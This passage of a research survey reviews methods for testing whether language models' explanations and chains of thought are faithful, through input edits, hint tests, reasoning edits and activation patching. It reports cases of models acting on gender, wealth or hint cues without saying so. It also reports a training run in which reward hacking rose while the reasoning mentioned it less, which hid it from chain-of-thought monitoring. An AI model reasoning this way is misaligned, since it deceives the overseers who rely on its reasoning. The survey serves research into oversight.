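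The selective explanations in the table mention 80% of the inserted words that changed the answer and 10% of those that didn't. These rates would give a correlation of 0.70 if half of all insertions changed the answer, but 0.26 if only 1.4% did. The explanations would distinguish the two kinds of words equally well in both cases, so correlations from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

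Siegel and colleagues' remedy, F-AUROC, treats the explanation as a classifier that predicts whether an inserted word was influential. For each length instruction, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of non-influential words mentioned, then compute the area under the resulting curve. An area of 0.5 means the mentions are uninformative, and 1 means they perfectly separate influential words from the others. The score doesn't depend on how many insertions were influential, and it gives a model credit for adding the most relevant factors first when it is allowed a longer explanation.

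Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, and every measure rose with task accuracy. This is good evidence about ordinary common-sense questions, where the real reason for a correct answer is usually one people would like to hear. The researchers warn that the pattern may not hold when people would disapprove of a model's real reason.

### From words to concepts

People usually want to know whether a concept, such as a candidate's gender or a patient's symptoms, affected an answer, rather than whether one adverb did. A concept may take up several words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are faithful at the level of concepts, a property they called causal concept faithfulness.

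In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a man of 54 and candidate B a woman of 26, each with some flattering traits. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited traits and age but never gender.

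To find such cases without knowing in advance where to look, the method proceeds as follows:

1. **Extract the concepts.** A second language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) lists the distinct concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages. It also gives each concept's current value and plausible alternatives, and assigns it to a broader category, such as demographics.
2. **Write counterfactual questions.** The same helper rewrites the question so that one concept has a different value, or so that its value is impossible to tell, and keeps the rest as it was.
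3. **Collect responses.** The model under test answers and explains every version 50 times.
4. **Estimate the causal effect.** This is how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes.
5. **Estimate the explanation-implied effect.** This is how often the explanations present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and altered questions. The helper model reads them and decides.
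6. **Compare the two.** The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two effects across its concepts.

For step 4 the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of Σ P(y | x with c′) log [ P(y | x with c′) / P(y | x) ]

Here x is the question, C the concept, c′ an alternative value and y an answer. CE is zero if the change has no effect, and it has no upper limit. In the nurse example, swapping the genders changed the answer frequencies from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%. With natural logarithms, those raw frequencies give a CE of 0.42, while the explanation-implied effect is zero.

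Fifty responses give noisy estimates, and a correlation over three or four concepts is noisier still. Matton and colleagues therefore fit a Bayesian hierarchical model, which uses data from all the questions to estimate the effects for each one. It assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size within a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. If gender strongly affects the answers to many hiring questions, the model shifts an uncertain estimate for another question towards a strong effect. A second hierarchical model does the same for the correlations. It first rescales both sets of effects to have equal spread, so that the slope of a regression line equals the correlation. It then assumes that the slopes for different questions cluster around a common value, which is the score for the dataset.

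### Social bias and medical questions

Matton and colleagues tried the method on 30 deliberately ambiguous questions that invite stereotyping. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is who is "generally incompetent". All three models nearly always chose "undetermined". Each cell below gives a concept's causal effect and then how often the explanations cited it:

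| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o explained that it refused to choose because the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the actions were just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. So the mention of rich and poor was part of why it had refused. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that steers models away from harmful questions about social groups. That is a harmless reason to refuse, but GPT-4o's explanations leave it out.

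GPT-3.5 has the best score but arguably the worse fault. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth so that the man asking for help was rich, it became more than twice as likely to call him incompetent, but its explanations didn't mention money. Claude's score of 0.45 hardly means anything, because none of the three concepts had much effect on its answers. The score's 90% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

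Across all 30 questions, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The intervals overlap so much (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5, 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o) that the order could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence against the finding that better models give more faithful explanations. A more useful result is that prompting the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful, and sometimes made them less so.

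On 30 patient cases from medical licensing exams, the scores were lower, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. In one case, a 19-year-old with signs of anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. They all mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

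### Hints that go unmentioned

In a hint test, the experimenter adds a strong cue to the prompt that points towards a particular answer. A typical hint is "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". The experimenter keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Turpin and colleagues popularized the test in 2023 and found that models followed the cues while their chains of thought gave other reasons. Chen and colleagues applied the test to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They considered chains of thought valuable for monitoring unwanted behaviour but insufficient on their own.

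Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the main result with three small models and three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking one option. In every combination, the test classed at least 80% of the switched answers as unfaithful. But they argue that the test measures only whether a model reports a hint.

Besides comparing the test with other metrics, including one that unlearns individual reasoning steps, they offer two arguments. One is that if a silent chain of thought is merely incomplete, asking again should sometimes bring the hint out. They sampled 128 responses per question and computed

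faithful@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b items from a. The result is the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint it reached almost 90% at k = 16. For the other two hints it stayed nearly flat in all three small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that lucky draws would have made it grow similarly for every hint, so the professor hint must be shaping the reasoning even when the model doesn't mention it.

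This argument is weak, because faithful@k rises with k whenever c is above zero. A model that mentions the hint in 10 of 100 responses has a faithful@1 of 10% and a faithful@16 of 84%, while one that mentions it in 1 of 100 has a faithful@16 of only 16%. The different curves could therefore reflect only how often models mention each kind of hint. Users also normally read just one explanation.

The program that judged whether a response mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their comparison with other metrics on responses that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions. That check doesn't solve the problem for faithful@k, because each extra response gives the program another chance to report a mention that isn't there.

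The other argument is better. It splits the hint's effect in two, using the probability p of the hinted answer:

- The direct effect is p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning).
- The indirect effect is p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning).

To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter takes reasoning that the model wrote when given the hint, but that doesn't mention the hint, and places it after the same question without the hint. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so these chains of thought did affect the models' answers.

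But that shows only that the answer depends on the reasoning, not that the reasoning faithfully explains the answer. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for A, and the argument then leads it to answer A. The reasoning affected the answer, but someone reading it would not learn that the professor's opinion prompted the argument. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the whole chain false. Still, the hint changed the answer, so the omission is serious for anyone who wants to know why the model answered as it did.

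### Training that teaches silence

Whether a model mentions a cause also depends on its training. To estimate how training affects a model's chain of thought, Google analysed an existing run in which training put direct pressure on the written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Google looked for reward hacks, which are ways to score well in training without doing the task as intended.

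Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. Google took this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the decrease in the first run.

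The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages are little evidence about Gemini 4 itself. It also isn't an input test, because Google identified the hacks from features of the solutions. It is relevant here because it shows that a model can hack more while admitting it less often. Anyone who had read only the chains of thought would have concluded that the model was hacking less.

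### Predicting the next answer

A more practical problem with hint tests is that hints now rarely change the strongest models' answers, which leaves few switched answers to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 already ignored such hints reliably and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), they propose a test that needs no hints. A faithful explanation reveals how a model decides, so it should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

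Suppose a model looks at a patient's data, predicts heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. An observer would then expect a different prediction for a similar but much younger patient. The researchers gave another language model, the predictor, the original question and answer, with or without the explanation, and had it predict the answer to the related question. Their score, normalized simulatability gain, is

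(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they have removed a third of its errors and the score is 0.33.

They tested 18 models with five predictors on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. They took the pairs from existing datasets instead of having a language model write the altered questions. For every model, explanations made the predictors more accurate, removing at most about a third of their errors. The smallest models scored much lower than the rest, but large models did not consistently beat medium-sized ones. The steady improvement with size that Siegel and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on the test.

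Madsen, Chandar and Reddy had objected in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) that observers in tests of this kind may predict from what they know about the world and not from the explanation. Giving the predictor the same question and answer in both conditions partly addresses this, but any sensible discussion of the question might still help. So Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the outside model was stronger. This is the study's best evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the model that wrote them.

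An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without giving the real reason for them. If it makes a case sound borderline, the observer can infer that a small change might change the answer, even if every reason in the explanation is wrong. Average scores also hide bad failures. GPT-5.2 explained one moral choice by saying that it doesn't actively cause harm. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, the model chose to cause harm, and its explanations never mentioned gender.

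### Rewarding models for naming causes

If a test can score an explanation, the score can serve as a reward in training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a test of how well explanations help predict the model's answers to related inputs. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses tests that insert words into the input or add user hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

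In one example, the researchers ask a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the answer to Jordan wanting the credit, the model's explanation should mention the secrecy. During training, an explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that changed the answer or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The researchers balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer, since a model could otherwise do well by never mentioning an insertion.

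The researchers first tried ordinary supervised training on a simpler task, in which the model answers yes or no to whether an insertion changed its decision. On random words, the correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54. But when asked to explain its answers, the model still rarely named the words it could now identify. Rewarding the explanations themselves raised the phi-CCT for random words to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B.

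The results for user hints are harder to assess because the paper reports the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both the yes-or-no training and the rewarded explanations, which are different tasks. One pair may be a copying error, so the random-word figures are safer to rely on.

Cheah and colleagues checked for cheating and found that explanations did not copy more from the question, though they did become shorter. A subtler problem is that they measured which insertions were influential only once, before training. Training then changed the model, so a word that had flipped its answer before may no longer have done so. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels rather than from better explanations. Measuring influence again at every step would settle this.

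It is also unclear how general the learned habit is. Llama trained on random words scored 0.18 on user hints, which it had not seen in training. This suggests that it had learned a little about disclosing influences in general. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on hints did not carry over to random words in either model. Anyone who trains a model on one kind of insertion should therefore test it on others before trusting its explanations.

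### What else an edit changes

Tests that edit a question assume that the edit changes what the experimenter thinks it changes. Random insertions often produce strange sentences. In 2024 Siegel and colleagues had a language model pick the most natural 20% of them. By 2025 they had found that many of those were still highly unnatural, and kept only the top 5%, which still included a teacher who wants her class to "exultantly enjoy a field trip". If a model changes its answer because the sentence reads oddly, and not because of what the adverb means, an explanation that omits the adverb may be less misleading than it looks. One could check this by trying several equally odd words in the same place. If they all change the answer, the particular word probably isn't the reason.

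Rewriting whole concepts produces better sentences but makes it harder to change only one thing. Matton and colleagues' definition assumes that each concept can vary while the others stay fixed, but many can't. Replacing the university on a CV may also change what a reader infers about the candidate's home town and family income. If the model's decision then changes, the experimenter knows that something about the university mattered but not what. The helper model that rewrites the questions also makes mistakes, so someone has to check a sample of its edits. Pairs of questions from existing datasets avoid artificial wording but give the experimenter less control over what differs between the two questions.

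Tests that make one edit at a time can also miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a hiring model accepts any CV that contains "leadership" or "initiative" and rejects all others. If a CV contains both words, deleting either one doesn't change the decision, so the test would suggest that neither matters. An explanation that cites "leadership" would then look unfaithful, even though deleting both words would get the candidate rejected.

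The anorexia case may have this problem. The patient's low blood pressure and slow pulse fit the diagnosis, but the question also describes her as anorexic and refusing meals. The diagnosis is still obvious without the vital signs, so their small measured effect doesn't prove that Claude ignored them. The finding that Claude's explanations omitted the influence of her mental status is more secure, because changing her mental status alone changed the answers.

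Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once. That would catch the two keywords, but the number of responses needed grows quickly. A question with ten concepts has 45 pairs, so testing them all at 50 responses each takes 2,250 responses.

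## Tests that change the written reasoning

An experimenter can also keep the question the same, edit the model's chain of thought, and have the model answer from the edited version. If the answer changes, it depended on the reasoning, though the reasoning may still leave out other influences on the answer.

These tests require more access than input tests, because the experimenter has to put text where the model's own reasoning would go. Commercial models often have safeguards that make this difficult. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tried supplying the text in an ordinary conversation instead, but models frequently treated it as the user's. Most of the results below therefore come from models with downloadable weights.

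### Four ways to damage a chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, which describes four changes:

- Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences made no difference to it.
- Insert a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model may have been ignoring that sentence.
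- Paraphrase the reasoning. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.
- Replace the reasoning with filler, such as rows of dots. If the dots help as much as the reasoning did, the benefit came from extra computation that the words need not describe.

A tester can insert a mistake into the eyeglasses steps by replacing "Refract means to bend light" with "Refract means to bounce light back" and letting the model continue from there. If the model then writes "Which object bounces light back? Mirrors do" and answers "mirrors", the answer depended on the written definition. If it still answers "eyeglasses", the definition seems not to have mattered, though the model may have detected the mistake.

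Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. They plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the mistake, then measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that the answer never changed. These are four of the tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, cutting short | Area, inserting mistakes |
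| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended on its reasoning far more in algebra than in school science, where they hardly depended on it at all. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

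Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, and replacing it with dots never improved accuracy. So there was no sign that the model's wording carried hidden information or that the extra text helped by allowing more computation. These results come from one 2023 model and may not hold for later ones.

Model size also affected how much answers depended on the written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the larger model could already answer without the reasoning. Results on addition problems supported this, because dependence fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier.

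Zaman and Srivastava later reused the filler test to measure whether losing the reasoning affects the answer. They replaced the whole chain with a single "..." and counted the reasoning as faithful if the answer changed. The original test measured whether the model could answer as well with dots in place of the reasoning.

### Scoring single steps

Recording only whether the answer changed misses smaller effects. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, score each step by how much less likely the original answer becomes when they change that step:

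sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here q is the question, r the original reasoning, r⁽ⁱ⁾ the reasoning with step i changed, and a the original answer. If the probability of "eyeglasses" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log(0.9/0.3) = log 3, or about 1.1.

They replace the step with an irrelevant fact from a similar domain, reworded to match the model's style. They then have to decide what to do with the steps that follow, and they tried three options. These are the average scores for Qwen3-8B, after ordinary training for accuracy, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on yes-or-no questions that combine several facts (StrategyQA):

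| What happens to later steps | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model writes new ones | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| They stay as they were | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| They go, along with step i | 3.47 | 0.15 |

A model that writes new steps can correct the damage. If the old steps stay, the last one may state the result, which the model can then copy. Removing everything from step i onwards prevents both problems, but it measures the combined effect of several steps, which is presumably why the maths score is so much higher.

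A score of zero is also hard to interpret. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to say whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. It wrote four sensible steps and answered yes, but every step scored 0.000. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the answer was predetermined. That may be right, but the model could have found everything it needed in the question, which included the information that funerals are sombre and don't usually involve dancing.

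A step can also affect the answer indirectly, by influencing a later step. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) estimate how each part of the output depends on the parts before it. They delete earlier parts and fit a linear model that predicts a later part's log probability based on which earlier parts remain. This could show that step 1 of a calculation led to step 2 and step 2 led to the answer, even if step 1 had no direct effect on the answer.

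### Steps with almost no effect

A test that only removes or damages a step can miss one that was sufficient for the answer but not necessary. The True-Thinking Score, from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measures both properties:

N = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

S = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

Here y is the answer the model gives after its complete reasoning, s is the step, and C is everything written before the step. A prime marks a version whose numbers the experimenters have slightly changed. N shows whether the step is needed when the earlier steps are sound. S shows whether a sound step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are wrong.

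Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are damaged. The TTS is ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. Testing necessity alone would give 0.02, and the step would look irrelevant.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it has minimal causal effect on the answer. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B had a causal effect score of 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For a smaller DeepSeek model on competition problems, the average score was around 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. In some of the low-scoring steps, the model appeared to check its own work.

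I doubt that all these steps are decorative, because the experimenters ask for the answer immediately after the step they are scoring. Early in a long calculation, the model may not yet be able to predict the answer, so altering a number there changes little, even if every later line depends on it. Consistent with this, later steps scored higher on average, and most low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

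The pruning results have the same weakness. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning steps, the model kept most of its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. But the remaining steps may contain results that the model worked out in the deleted ones.

A training experiment is better evidence that some steps are dispensable. After training on 300 pruned chains, a smaller Nemotron model cut its average reasoning on MATH from 732 tokens to 488 and stayed at 88% accuracy. (Zhao and colleagues call this a 66% reduction, but the figures give 33%.)

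### Where in the chain the influence lies

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a different pattern, in which influence peaks and then drops towards the end of the chain. They corrupt one step, cut everything after it, and compare the model's confidence with its confidence after the full, correct chain:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

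LD is the model's raw output score for the right answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer, scaled so that different models can be compared. An NLDD of 50 means that the corruption halved this difference, and a negative value means that the corruption increased it.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples each of bracket matching, formal logic and school maths. They place the peak at 70–85% of the way through the chain and suggest that one could cut the rest. Their peak positions fit this poorly:

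| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Bracket matching | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Formal logic | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Only three of the nine peaks fall between 70% and 85%. On formal logic, two of the models peaked at the last step, so there were no later steps to cut.

The method also combines two effects, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. A late step may score low because the model doesn't use it, or because the earlier steps, which are still there, already determine the answer. Corrupting an early step also removes every step after it, so its score includes the effect of losing them. The study compares positions within a chain, so it doesn't establish that long chains have less influence overall than short ones.

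Gemma answered 99% of the formal logic questions correctly, but its average NLDD was −52.5, so damaging the reasoning increased its confidence in the right answer. The content of the steps therefore did not produce that answer.

### Whether the answer follows openly

A change in confidence doesn't reveal whether the final text still makes sense. A model might accept a false premise, argue from it for several lines, and then give its original answer without comment. The RFEval benchmark is designed to catch this. It works with stances, where a passage's stance is the answer it argues for, and a model passes on a question if it meets three conditions:

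1. In its normal output, the reasoning and answer have the same stance, or the model openly identifies what was wrong when it changes its mind.
2. The same holds after the experimenters plant a flawed argument at the start of its reasoning.
3. The planted argument changes the stance of the model's subsequent reasoning or of its answer.

OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments, each leading to a particular wrong answer. After screening, 7,186 questions remained in seven areas, including code, maths, law and paper reviewing. Han and colleagues scored only the cases where the planted argument opposed the model's original stance, because an argument that agreed with it would give the model no reason to change.

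Across twelve models, 49.7% of the scored outputs failed. Pass rates ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, they were lowest for code (24%) and maths (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that a mistake in maths or code forces the model to change course, often without saying so, whereas a legal argument can start from many points and still be coherent.

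Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument. This makes the benchmark more informative than a count of changed answers, because an unstated correction misleads anyone who reads the reasoning. Training seems to affect how often models fail. After reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers and formatting, the pass rate of a version of MiMo-7B that had learned from examples fell from 60% to 46%. For Olmo-3-7B, the rate fell from 61% to 51%.

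Under the third condition, however, a model can fail even when it is completely open about how it treated the planted argument. Suppose it reads an argument for mirrors, writes that the argument is wrong because refracting means bending, and answers "eyeglasses" as before. It fails because neither its stance nor its answer has changed. This only partly affects the headline figure, because lack of influence caused fewer failures than inconsistency did.

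Even the consistency condition treats the planted argument as the model's own. Magistral-Small and OpenAI's gpt-oss models often failed at the point where the planted text ended and their own began. Their output should have explained why it dropped the argument, but it's a stretch to call their reasoning unfaithful for not continuing an argument they didn't write.

### Edits with one right consequence

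In Lanham and colleagues' example of an inserted mistake, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%. The answer changed, but because 6% wasn't among the options, it was unclear which one the model should have chosen.

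*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points. If an experimenter changes a three-point item from true to false, the grade must fall by three points.

They first check whether the model's answer follows from its own structure, then edit the structure and check whether the new answer follows from that. Averaging their scores for twelve models gives:

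| Task | Structure | Answer follows before the edit | Answer follows before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist with points | 63% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking a statement against a table | Database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of each variable's value | 46% | 23% |

On three of the four tasks, models that looked consistent often stopped following the structure once someone edited it. This is a problem for a teacher who corrects a checklist and expects the grade to change.

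One possible reason is that the models struggle to apply the rule. To test this, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that applied the rule, so the models only had to pass it the structure. The gap between the two columns mostly fell below three percentage points. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the calculation.

That can't be the whole explanation. On the programming task, Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own record 74% of the time before the record was edited, but only 17% of the time afterwards. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the program's result without using the edited record. The tool prevented this by requiring the model to copy the record instead of producing the answer itself. Copying a structure when the task requires it is weak evidence that the model would otherwise rely on that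 structure.

Somov and colleagues also told two 8-billion-parameter models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should follow it anyway. This addresses the defense that the model was right to rely on the program because the edited record was false. The instructions had erratic effects. For Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that followed the structure both before and after the edit rose from 52% to as much as 63% on chemistry grading, stayed at 30% on programs, and fell from 31% to 21% on factual claims under the most forceful instructions. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edit worked better than instructions on grading, where the share reached 73%, but not on factual claims.

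Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This may be due more to the questions than to the edits, because the experimenters could only make corrections where the model had already got the structure wrong, and those questions were probably harder.

### Contradicting an explanation

The tests so far edit reasoning that the model reads before it answers. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *FaithLM* to explanations written after the answer. They argue that contradicting the content of a faithful explanation should shift the answer.

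An earlier version of *FaithLM* (2024) shows how this works. A model says that the positive poles of two magnets can't pull each other closer, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A second model writes the opposite, that similar poles pull each other closer. The experimenters put this statement in front of the question and ask again. The score is

S = f(X) − f(X | ¬E)

where f(X) is the model's original output for question X and ¬E is the contradicted explanation. Here the answer changed from no to yes, so the explanation counted as faithful. The method then has a language model revise the explanation repeatedly to raise the score. In the earlier version, 20 rounds produced higher scores than two other ways of generating explanations, with Vicuna-7B and Phi-2 as the models under test.

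The magnet example doesn't support the conclusion. The experimenters told the model that similar poles attract and then asked whether two similar poles attract. Any cooperative reader would say yes, whatever had led to the first answer. Chuang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the score is sound, but a model can score high just by accepting the prompt's premise.

Revising explanations to raise the score may make this worse. An explanation that only restates the answer ("positive poles can't pull each other closer") has an opposite that reveals the new answer, so it should score very well while explaining nothing. The earlier study found that the revised explanations agreed more with ones written by people, which makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful.

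### When the answer stays the same

Researchers usually treat an unchanged answer after an edit as evidence that the model ignored its reasoning, but the model may instead have read the edited step and corrected it. Swaroop and colleagues found that when a step scored below 0.5, the model had typically either ignored the edit or corrected itself. These behaviours are very different, because a model has to process an error to correct it.

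A model can also recover the missing fact from elsewhere. On factual claims, Somov and colleagues' models averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist, so they had another way to reach the verdict when the checklist was wrong. For the eyeglasses question, the model can draw on its knowledge of what "refract" means, which is stored in its weights and doesn't change when the written definition does. The model may have used the written definition in the original run and relied on its stored knowledge only when the two disagreed.

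Experimenters can narrow down the possibilities by letting the model continue after the edit and checking whether it openly corrects the mistake. They can also have the model answer without written reasoning first, to see whether it needed the steps at all. Editing the text cannot remove the same information from the model's weights, so Tutek and colleagues train the model to unlearn the step instead.

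### When the answer changes

A changed answer is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the answer depends on the reasoning. The model may just be following whatever text it is given. In RFEval, a model that coherently accepts a planted argument passes even though its answer is wrong, which Han and colleagues call being "faithfully wrong".

Swaroop and colleagues trained models to continue reasoning after an irrelevant step. When they also trained Qwen3-8B on the right answers, it had an average step score of 1.33 on school maths and 87% accuracy. Without the right answers, the score was 3.14 and accuracy was 39%. By this measure, the model trained without them depends much more on its reasoning, but few people would prefer its explanations.

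A change in the answer shows even less when the explanation was written after the answer, because adding the opposite statement to the prompt creates a new influence, and the test measures the effect of that influence.

The model may also be reacting to the disturbance in the text rather than to the change in meaning. Swaroop and colleagues found that the text was usually incoherent when step scores rose above 8, and incoherent text can make any answer less likely. Researchers can check for this by making a harmless edit to the same step. If changing "Refract means to bend light" to "To refract is to bend light" lowers the probability of "eyeglasses" as much as the false definition does, the false definition's effect doesn't show whether the model used the step's meaning.

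## Tests that change the model's internal activations

In activation patching, the experimenter leaves the text alone and replaces some of the model's internal values in one run with values from another. If the answer changes, the replaced values affect it. This can help show which part of the computation carries a reasoning step's influence, which is hidden when the written reasoning is edited because the edit affects everything the model computes afterwards. Patching requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't do it with models whose weights are secret.

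### Restoring one value at a time

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called a hidden state, using the layer below and the hidden states of earlier tokens. A question of 20 tokens in a model with 30 layers therefore produces 600 hidden states. To patch one of them, the experimenter runs the model three times:

1. **Clean run.** Ask the original question, save all the hidden states and record the probability of the model's answer.
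2. **Corrupted run.** Change the question so that the model prefers a different answer, and record the probability of the original answer again.
3. **Patched run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer put back the hidden state from the clean run. Let the model compute the rest as usual and record the probability once more.

The restored effect, also called the indirect effect, is

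IE = P(y | corrupted run with h restored) − P(y | corrupted run)

where y is the original answer and h the hidden state. Suppose a model gives "eyeglasses" a probability of 0.90 when the question says "refracts" and 0.10 when it says "reflects". Restoring the last token's hidden state at layer 12 raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50. The restored effect is 0.40 out of a possible 0.80, so this one hidden state brings back half of what the new word took away.

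Some researchers report that share directly. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, calculate it as

(M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

where M is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the strongest alternative.

Repeating the patched run for every token and layer shows where the effects are. A large effect means that a hidden state is sufficient to restore the answer, at least partly, but not that the clean run needed it. To test whether the clean run needed it, the experimenter has to patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one.

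### Comparing the answer's map with the explanation's

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use these maps to score explanations that a model writes after its answer. They make one map for the answer (C_a) and another for the explanation (C_e), averaging over the explanation's tokens. Their metric, Causal Faithfulness, is

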